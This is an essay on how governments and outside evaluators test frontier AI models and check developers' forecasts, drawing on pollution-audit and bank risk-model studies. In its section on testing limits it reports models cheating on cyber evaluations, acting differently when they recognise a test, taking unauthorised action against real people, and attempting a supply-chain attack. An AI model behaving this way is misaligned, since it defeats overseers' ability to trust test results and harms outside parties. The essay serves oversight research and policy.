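### Evaluators with employee-like access

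In September 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge could cover anything from reading a finished report to spending months working inside a company.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. If that worked, it would remove much of the information asymmetry, at least for the evaluators.

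"Employee-like" is a loose description. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for its study of acceleration, and that it did most of the study before the announcement.

One objection to even a generous version of the arrangement is that the evaluators are not independent enough. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for the acceleration study, which avoids the problem of auditors being paid by those they audit. But it did accept free use of Anthropic's models, and it could not do such work without the company's permission. One team member had also received a job offer from Anthropic. That person declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the person's work.

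METR's published conclusions are the best reply to this objection. An evaluator anxious to please would be unlikely to have written that a client's evidence was inadequate, or that its models had plausibly crossed a threshold that the company said they had not. The more realistic worry is that an evaluator might hold back in milder ways, such as not complaining about a redaction. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

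Staffing is a more practical problem. The study took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work, and covered one main question about one company. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would take roughly a dozen specialists working full time. That would cost very little by the industry's standards, but the people who can do it are the ones AI companies most want to hire. Adding evaluators, as Anthropic is doing, helps only if they are as expert as METR.

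The most serious objection is that a developer can withdraw access it grants voluntarily. During the acceleration study, METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Employee-like access does not prevent this, because the employer still decides what its employees may see. Defenders can fairly answer that no law would have produced the study in 2026, and that lawmakers can learn from voluntary arrangements what to require. The SAFE AI Act, the draft bill that would put government evaluators inside AI companies, would make such an arrangement a legal duty.

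Reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI says an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

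The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replies that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the company's rules allowed. Companies need to protect secrets, and an employee can break a reasonable rule while doing useful safety work. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, its remaining staff now have a reason to be guarded with METR, and interviews with guarded employees are much less useful. Developers and evaluators could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before a review starts, which employees may discuss which subjects.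 The developer could also promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those terms.

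## Government testing of AI models and its limits

A government that tests a model itself depends less on what the developer writes about it, and the developer cannot fire the testers. Britain, the United States and the European Union each have an office that can do such tests. The offices differ greatly in funding, legal power and openness, but all three can judge a finished model much better than they can predict what the next one will be able to do.

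### What the three offices can do

Britain's AI Security Institute lists more than 100 technical staff, and its leaders have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. It opened in November 2023 and had tested more than 30 frontier systems by late 2025. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, and with attracting top specialists despite paying less than companies do.

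The UK's AI Security Institute cannot legally make a company hand over a model, so it relies on goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its access to unreleased models has been under threat. When the minister Feryal Clark was asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, she replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That approach suits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice better than a model that can attack the networks of people who never use it.

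Companies have often given the institute access anyway. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Three months later Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, and the institute had no power to require it.

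The American office, until recently called CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, calls it "tiny" and puts its funding at $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which must therefore be around $80 million.

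CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with five companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, did not provide for public transparency. The US government has more influence over developers than the centre's formal powers suggest. According to the same briefing, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Seeing this happen gives companies good reason to cooperate with government testers, but also a reason to be careful about what information they volunteer.

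The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses. Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to evaluate a model itself, either because a company's documents are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It can request access to source code and appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It is also the only one of the three offices to which developers have promised estimates, with dates, of what their models will be able to do.

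The Office's capacity to run tests is more limited. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but they also work on research, industrial policy and the Act's other rules, so probably only a minority could test a frontier model. The same year, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with evaluating dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so the Office will probably contract out much of its testing.

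| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Very small, with no permanent director | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks |
| Money | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year | About €9 million offered for outside testing help in 2025 |
| Can it compel access? | No | No | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Unreleased models | Often, with the company's consent | Often, with the company's consent | Its legal reach before release is partly in doubt |
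| Does it publish tests? | Yes, frequently | Stopped by August 2026 | No regular series |
| Does it publish forecasts? | Trends, but not dated probabilities | Apparently not | No; it receives companies' estimates in confidence |

The office with the most power to demand a model therefore seems to have the least experience testing one. A government would need both that power and that experience to rely less on developers.

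### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump created a second American testing process, led by security agencies, when he signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI under either name and gives its parent body, NIST, only a consulting role.

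The process starts with a classified benchmark that measures how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop it. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

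A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can then choose these partners together. These steps are voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or approval before release.

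The government has access for at most 30 days before trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, and the announcement on 7 April is treated as the release to partners, the government's access would have begun on 8 March at the earliest, when Anthropic's staff had already been using the model for 12 days. A month is long enough to run many tests and warn the owners of vulnerable systems, but too short for slower preparations.

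The first voluntary step is the part of the order that comes closest to giving the government early warning, because a developer can bring in an unfinished model. But the developer decides when to ask, and a company that doesn't want its model designated has little reason to ask early.

The order also covers only hacking. A model that greatly helped with biological weapons or sped up AI research, but had only ordinary hacking ability, would not qualify. The order also counts its 30 days back from a planned release, and there is no such release when a company keeps a model for its own staff.

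The Congressional Research Service says gaps could also arise if major developers decline to take part, the threshold is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models and cyber threats would be attractive to hackers. The best argument for the order is speed, since the administration finished the framework in two months and Congress has yet to pass any of its three major bills.

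### A threshold that outsiders cannot read

A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework for testing AI models was complete, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The White House had still not released it on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

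A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the government to publish its secret framework for evaluating AI models. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, writes that the large companies have read the framework while most open-source developers have not. The non-profit Protect Democracy filed a records request and a lawsuit, and the government responded with 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that these pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

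Some of the secrecy is reasonable. If the agencies published their hacking tasks, developers could train models on them, deliberately or by accident, and criminals could study them. The British institute also withholds the details of its most dangerous tests, but it publishes many of its results and explains its methods. The American government could publish the framework's procedures without revealing the tasks.

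The secrecy also makes forecasting harder, because independent forecasters cannot estimate when a company will build its first covered frontier model without knowing the threshold. Developers that have read the framework or received their own test results may be able to make much better estimates. The framework could therefore reduce the information gap between developers and federal agencies while widening the one between developers and everyone else.

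In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. These centres already work with the agencies, have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision.

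This seems a good idea, particularly because the public cannot check a classified test. Liu considers the extra time manageable, but it would have to be very short if the assessors worked within the 30 days instead of checking the benchmark in advance.

### CAISSI and the White House

In April the administration hired a director for the civilian testing centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the centre's acting director.

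In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, director of its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Associated Press then cited two unnamed former officials who said the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

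Critics told the news agency that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official's explanation to The Information was that the centre had coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a finding, but the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would struggle to notice if someone did. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute still published a joint test with the centre. The test found that the open model Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading American closed models. *Updates on AISI's work* lists it among the institute's own publications.

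Some developers want a stronger federal testing centre. OpenAI, for example, asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may prefer one competent federal tester to many state ones, and its customers value a good result from a respected tester.

Federal officials can presumably still read the centre's findings, but state regulators and independent forecasters have to go back to relying on developers' accounts. Outsiders will also find it harder to plot trends, because that requires a series of comparable results.

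### What companies do with the findings

A government test can reduce a risk only if someone acts on the results. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence of such action in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which the Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

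Casper and his colleagues classified a minority of the findings, 211, as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

The researchers then searched public records for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They could document some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

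The 86% figure may include warnings that companies acted on, because a study of public records cannot detect fixes that companies made quietly or announced without mentioning who had found the problem. Companies have reasons to do both, since a detailed announcement can help attackers and embarrass the company. Some of the findings were also only a few months old when the study appeared.

The study also cannot show how well companies respond to private warnings. Until December 2025 the British AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some of its most useful work may have led to a private conversation and a quick fix, neither of which would appear in the data. The data could also overstate outside testers' influence, because a company may credit them for a change it would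 have made anyway.

If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154 findings, 77 of the 179 (43%) would still have no response. The real share could be much lower or higher, and outsiders have no way to find out. The Belfer Center study therefore concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. It recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the fixes and follow up.

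Such procedures would also help with forecasting. An official who knows that testers found a way around a model's safeguards in March, but not how the company responded, cannot tell whether the same method is likely to work on the next model.

### Trends that are not forecasts

The British AI Security Institute's work on trends comes closest to official forecasting. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, combined two years of tests. The best models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a person at least an hour in late 2023, and over 40% by mid-2025. The success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%.

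In the same document, the institute called its eight-month doubling time for hacking abilities an upper bound, meaning the true figure might be shorter. Its estimate two months later was indeed shorter.

The institute warns that the document "should not be read as a forecast". The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) likewise describes its purpose as showing what systems can and cannot currently do. The institute also chose not to compare particular developers. An official could use the trends to judge whether a company's forecast is very different from what the industry as a whole would suggest, but not whether that company usually forecasts well.

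Forecasters who extend the trend assume that the tests will keep measuring the same thing. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that giving AI agents more computing power per task changed their scores, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. A trend can therefore steepen partly because testers allowed more computing power. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check what the model did before they trust the score. Models can sometimes recognise a test and may then behave differently, which makes a reassuring result less reliable.

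Results from only a few attempts are also imprecise. Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated network takeover in three of ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance could have been anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A model that failed all ten times could still have had a chance of up to about 30%. One simulation like this can show that an attack is possible, but it is a poor guide to how fast models are improving, which averages over many tasks measure better.

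The institute's comparison of open and closed models may be more useful for planning. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it after release. In July 2026 the institute reported that two recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

An official can use this to make a rough forecast. If a closed model released in December 2026 can break into a certain kind of network, an open model will probably be able to do so between April and July 2027. The gap between closed and open models has changed before and could change again. But officials can make the forecast without information about anyone's training plans, and it gives the owners of those networks an approximate deadline for securing them.

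The institute has been less definite about how frontier AI will develop. On 29 November the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the institute says that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this seems to be accelerating development, though how far it will go is "highly uncertain". The institute also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

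This is probably a fair summary of the evidence. But a prime minister deciding how quickly to act would also want to know whether the institute's staff think fully automated AI research is more likely to arrive in one year or in five, and how confident they are. An honest estimate, such as "20% by the end of 2027", would express their uncertainty just as well and be much easier to plan around.

### From a finished model to the next one

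Better access to today's models would not by itself tell a regulator what is coming, because the two tasks require different information.

| What a test can show about a finished model | What a regulator needs to know about the next one |
|---|---|
| Which hacking or biology tasks it can do | Which further tasks the next model will do, and when |
| How far it has improved on earlier models | Whether that pace will continue |
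| How much better it gets with more computing power per task | How much computing power and which new methods the developer will use in training |
| Whether testers can get around its safeguards | Whether stronger safeguards will be ready in time |

The institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do. One reason is that outside programmers build better software around a model after its release. In late 2024, such software raised success on one programming benchmark by almost 40%.

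Testing a model's abilities also does not show how a company will run its product. According to Hansard, the MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the House of Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images.

Testing is also becoming riskier. During a routine hacking evaluation at the British institute in 2026, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install). It has since made its testing systems more secure and says it has more to do. A government that tests the most dangerous models needs strong security, which is expensive for an office with $10 million a year.

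Officials could get closer to forecasting by testing a model while the developer is still training it. Suppose a version with a quarter of the planned training solves 20% of a hacking test and a version with half solves 35%. If the next doubling adds as much as the last one, the fully trained version will solve about 50%. Reinforcement learning could then add a lot more, as it did for OpenAI's o1 and o3. The estimate would be rough, but the government would not have to rely on the developer for it. Evaluators working inside a company would be well placed to make it if the company let them see the early versions.

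The offices could also practise forecasting with almost no extra work. Before each test, staff could write down the score they expect and how confident they are, then compare their forecast with the result. If the British and American offices had done this from the beginning, each would now have dozens of graded predictions, while developers' public forecasts have produced about five results.

If regulators asked developers to forecast test scores, government testing offices could supply the tests. A company then could not grade itself, and it could not train its model on the tasks as long as the government kept them secret. The tests would have to be hard enough that next year's model does not get everything right. But if every current model scores close to zero, forecasters have no trend to extend. That is probably why OpenAI left the hardest problems out of its GPT-4 forecast.

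## Statistical studies of self-reporting in pollution control, banking and budgets

So far, AI developers' public forecasts can be checked against only about five results, too few to measure a bias. Factories, banks and finance ministries have been reporting on themselves for decades, and economists have compared thousands of those reports with independent measurements or with what happened later. The comparisons show how large the bias can become when a report has consequences. In one case, researchers also ran a randomised trial of ways to reduce it.

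### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. As safeguards, the rules barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to decertify firms that cheated. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (around $500) per audit on average, and a proper audit could cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

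In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year trial covered 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules. The researchers randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

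Under the old rules, the auditors' readings were very misleading. Auditors reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Theory predicts this clustering just below a threshold. An innocent explanation, such as factories cleaning up just enough to comply, does not fit the data, because the engineers' repeat readings would then have clustered there too.

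Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a factory as compliant. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme.

The factories under the new rules also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the factories. The size of the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting, since a few very high readings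 under the old rules account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped those readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped on its own, but the researchers had not randomised that step. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a generous flat fee and no checks could keep the money and invent the readings, and checks do less good if a factory can still hire an auditor known for leniency.

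Payment is a smaller problem in AI so far, since METR took no money for its study of Anthropic. But AI developers do decide which evaluators get access, much as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors. A regulator could assign the evaluators and have a government institute repeat a random fifth of their tests. These repeat tests could check the original results more reliably than in Gujarat, because a developer can save an exact copy of a model, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

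Random assignment of auditors would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the trial's first year, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, and random assignment makes little difference if there are only two or three. The Gujarat rules would also cover only the test results and small training runs behind a forecast, not the forecast itself.

### How a lower risk estimate saves a bank capital

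Banks have a more direct reason to understate the risk of their loans. A bank funds its loans partly with its shareholders' money, called capital, and mostly with deposits and other borrowing. Shareholders take the first losses when loans aren't repaid, so regulators require more capital for riskier loans. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks may estimate much of that risk themselves.

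The bank's model estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula set by regulators converts this probability into a risk weight. The bank multiplies the loan by the risk weight and must hold capital equal to 8% of the result. The table shows this calculation for an unsecured loan of €100 million to a company, using figures from *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021).

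| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 65% | €5.19 million |
| 0.49% | 73% | €5.85 million |
| 0.54% | 76% | €6.09 million |
| None (standard rule for an unrated company) | 100% | €8.00 million |

A bank that believes the chance of default is 0.54% but reports 0.38% needs €0.9 million less capital and can use that capital to support other lending. About one such borrower in 185 defaults each year at 0.54%, and about one in 263 at 0.38%, so the supervisor can't tell which estimate is right from this loan and would need data on a great many.

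### German banks before and after their estimates counted

Behn and colleagues had data on 1,603 German banks, 45 of which chose to use their own models. These 45 made about half the loans. Supervisors had to approve the models one portfolio at a time, which took years. In the meantime, a bank's estimates set its capital requirement for some loans but not for others, though it reported both. Many companies also borrowed from two banks at once, one whose estimate set its capital requirement for the loan and one whose estimate did not.

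For the same company in the same year, banks' estimates of the chance that the company would default were 22% to 29% lower where the estimates affected capital. Differences in collateral or loan terms cannot explain the gap, because all the banks were supposed to be estimating the same probability.

The lower estimates were also wrong. For loans where the estimate counted, it averaged 1.8% between 2008 and 2012, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of those borrowers defaulted each year. Where the estimates did not count, they roughly matched defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high afterwards. Both groups of loans went through the financial crisis, so the crisis can't fully explain the underestimates.

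Banks seem to have known about the risk. They charged higher interest where their official risk estimates were lower, an average of 8.8% against 7.9%, although the researchers could work out the rates for only a small part of the sample. Behn and colleagues calculate that if capital requirements had reflected actual defaults, banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for the unsecured part of these loans.

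The bias came with new loans, not from banks cutting their estimates on the day a portfolio moved to the new system. Banks underestimated 2010 defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. One explanation they offer is that banks became less willing to enter unfavourable impressions of a borrower into the models once doing so raised the capital they had to hold.

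This suggests that regulators may not solve the problem by approving a forecasting method in advance. Supervisors had examined these models, and the approved ones were slightly better than the others at telling risky borrowers from safe ones, but their estimates were still too low. Approval also favoured the biggest firms. Banks that could afford the new system increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that could not. David Sacks fears that complicated AI rules would give large developers this kind of advantage.

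AI developers have a similar stake in their forecasts. A regulator could copy part of the German comparison by asking for forecasts of a model's scores on two similar tests, only one of which triggers a duty. If a company's forecasts were repeatedly too low on the test that triggers the duty but accurate on the other, that would be good evidence that it was shading them. The regulator would need many such pairs, though, and the company would probably work out what the second test was for. No AI regulator will have data like the German study's, which covered 66,045 lending relationships in 2008 alone, with an outcome for each within a year.

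### Different banks, same borrower

A regulator can detect some kinds of bias without waiting for outcomes. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) studies large American corporate loans that several banks had made jointly. It compares each bank's reported estimate of the chance that the borrower would default with the median estimate for the same loan in the same quarter.

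Among 15 banks between 2010 and 2013, the most optimistic bank reported default probabilities averaging 25% below the median, while the most cautious was 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk, and across whole loan portfolios their estimates differed from those of banks with more capital by as much as one percentage point. These differences matter because lowering an estimated default probability from 1.5% to 0.8% reduces the risk weight on a typical loan from about 90% to 75%.

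The same bank's estimates also fell relative to its peers' when its own capital fell, which a permanently more relaxed attitude to risk at low-capital banks would not explain. The link was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, where more information is public and banks have less room for judgement. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged, so these banks evidently set prices using information they left out of their reports. The published version, Plosser and Santos's *Banks' incentives and inconsistent risk models*, reaches the same main conclusions.

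Two studies disagree about which loans banks shade most, though both reason from the same capital formula, in which the risk weight rises steeply at low default probabilities and then flattens. Behn and colleagues argue that banks should shade most on safe loans, where a small change saves a lot of capital, and find that they do. Plosser and Santos argue that banks should shade most on risky loans, where it takes a bigger change to save the same amount, and they find that too. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring the gap in different ways. But because the formula can be used to explain both results, it does not support either of them much. The link between shading and scarce capital appears in both studies and is better evidence.

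A regulator could fairly easily try comparing AI developers' forecasts with one another. Developers usually forecast their own models, which are all different, but the regulator could ask every company when the first model from any developer will pass a named test. A company whose dates were always later than the median would stand out within a few rounds, before any of the dates arrived. The regulator still couldn't tell whether that company was slanting its forecasts or was right. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a bias that all the companies shared. Plosser and Santos's study has the same limit, because it measured banks against other banks and not against actual defaults.

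### Trading losses and a penalty that arrives late

Banks also estimate the risk of their trading, and these estimates can be checked against results every day. The usual measure is value at risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if a bank's estimates are accurate, its losses should exceed them about 0.63 times a quarter.

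Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these figures for 16 large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013, a total of 497 quarterly observations. The average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 during the crisis years of 2007–2009, and 0.15 afterwards. A regulator who checked only the overall average of 0.54, or only the first five years, would have thought the banks were careful.

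When a bank started a quarter with capital one standard deviation lower, its losses exceeded its reported risk 1.17 more times in that quarter, an increase equal to more than twice the overall average. Risk-taking alone does not explain this, because a bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher figure and exceed it no more often. The researchers compared banks within the same quarter and allowed for lasting differences between them, which accounts for much of the crisis's effect. But most of the excess losses happened in that single crisis, and it is hard to rule out that the banks losing capital also had the models that performed worst in it.

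Regulators set a bank's capital requirement at three times its reported risk over ten days. As a penalty for underreporting, they raised the multiplier if the bank's losses exceeded its reported daily figure five or more times in a year, up to a maximum of four if this happened ten or more times. The penalty was weak. Suppose a bank's true ten-day figure is €100 million, so an honest report requires €300 million of capital. The bank reports €75 million and needs only €225 million. If its gains and losses follow a normal distribution, its losses will exceed the reported daily figure on about ten days in a year, and the multiplier will rise to four. The bank will then need €300 million, the same amount an honest report would have required.

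The maximum multiplier therefore takes back the saving but adds almost no punishment, and it applies only after the bank has benefited for months. Begley and colleagues point out that a bank short of capital may find misreporting worthwhile, since it may be able to raise money more cheaply later or may never get caught. Banks that exceeded the limit five times also faced closer supervision. But those just past that point had almost five times as many failures in the next quarter as those just short of it, perhaps because they were already under closer supervision and had less to lose. Sizova (2022), in *Banks' Next Top Model*, used data on banks' revisions of their models and also concluded that the actual penalties fail to deter misreporting.

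Counting how often results exceed a stated limit would also work for AI forecasts. A regulator could ask a developer to give, for each of 20 tests, a score it is 90% sure its next model will not exceed. An honest and well-calibrated company would be wrong on about two. If the results were independent, it would be wrong on six or more only about 1% of the time. They would not be fully independent, because a single research advance can raise many scores at once, so the regulator should expect long periods with few failures and then several together, as with the banks. The study also suggests that regulators should be most suspicious when a low forecast benefits the company most, for example just before a share sale or when it has fallen behind a rival.

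### The output floor

Bank regulators eventually limited how much a bank could gain from its own estimates. The Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, accepted that "incentives exist to minimise risk weights" when banks' models determine how much capital they must hold, according to a summary from the Bank for International Settlements. It also decided that banks cannot reliably model some assets, such as loans to borrowers who rarely default, because there are too few defaults to learn from. It withdrew permission to use internal models for some assets.

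For the rest, the committee added an output floor. A bank's risk-weighted total under its own models may not fall below 72.5% of the total under the regulators' standard weights, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains. The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so this example assumes a bank that makes only loans like those in the earlier table. The standard rule requires €8 million per loan, so the floor is €5.8 million. A bank that believes the figure is 0.54% but reports 0.38% now needs €5.8 million instead of €5.19 million. Honest reporting would require €6.09 million, so the floor recovers about two thirds of the shortfall.

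The floor is attractive because it does this without anyone having to prove that the bank understated its risk. The drawback is that a bank that honestly and correctly estimates 0.38% must also hold the extra capital. Once a bank is at the floor, small changes in its estimates don't affect the capital it must hold, so it has no reason to lie further and no financial reason to improve its model.

The floor is likely to affect a sizeable minority of banks. Risk.net's *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks* reported an older projection that it would determine the capital requirement for almost a quarter of them by 2028, up from 6% at the end of 2021. The average effect is modest. The Basel Committee used data from the end of 2024 to estimate that the final reforms as a whole would raise minimum capital by 2.1% across 84 large international banks, according to *Basel III reforms expected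 to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%*. The EU published its version of the floor in June 2024, according to the industry association ISLA.

American regulators proposed to go further in March 2026. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026), the largest banks would use one set of calculations instead of two. The law firm Orrick (2026) says this would eliminate the approaches that rely on banks' internal models. But ending self-assessment does not necessarily make rules stricter. The agencies expected the whole package, which includes other changes, to slightly reduce the capital in the banking system.

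An AI regulator could set a similar floor under developers' forecasts. Suppose public trends suggest that a model will pass a dangerous threshold in 12 months, but its developer forecasts 30. The developer might be right about its own plans. Under a floor of 72.5%, it would have to assume that it will progress at least 72.5% as fast as the public trend, and so have its safeguards ready within about 16.5 months. It would lose most of what it could gain by reporting a late date, but still get some credit for a slower plan.

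Bank regulators could base the floor on a decent standard estimate because they had decades of data on defaults. AI has only a few years of test results, and the British institute's trend for cyber capabilities had predicted slower progress than Mythos showed. If the standard estimate is too low, the floor will be too low as well. A floor would also do nothing about a company that overstates its progress to impress investors.

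### Official budget forecasts

Finance ministries, like AI developers, partly control what they forecast. A government predicts its deficit and also decides how much to spend. It often has a reason to be optimistic, because a forecast of strong growth makes its spending plans look affordable and lets it meet a legal deficit limit without cutting spending.

In *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), the economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts from 33 countries with actual results. Governments overestimated their budget balances by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. The bias was larger during booms, which governments tended to assume would last.

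Countries bound by the euro area's budget rules were even more optimistic than the others. In a 2013 study with Jesse Schreger, Frankel found that euro-area governments were especially optimistic when their deficits were above the legal ceiling of 3% of GDP. They forecast a rapid improvement that did not happen. A developer near a capability threshold has a similar incentive to make favorable forecasts.

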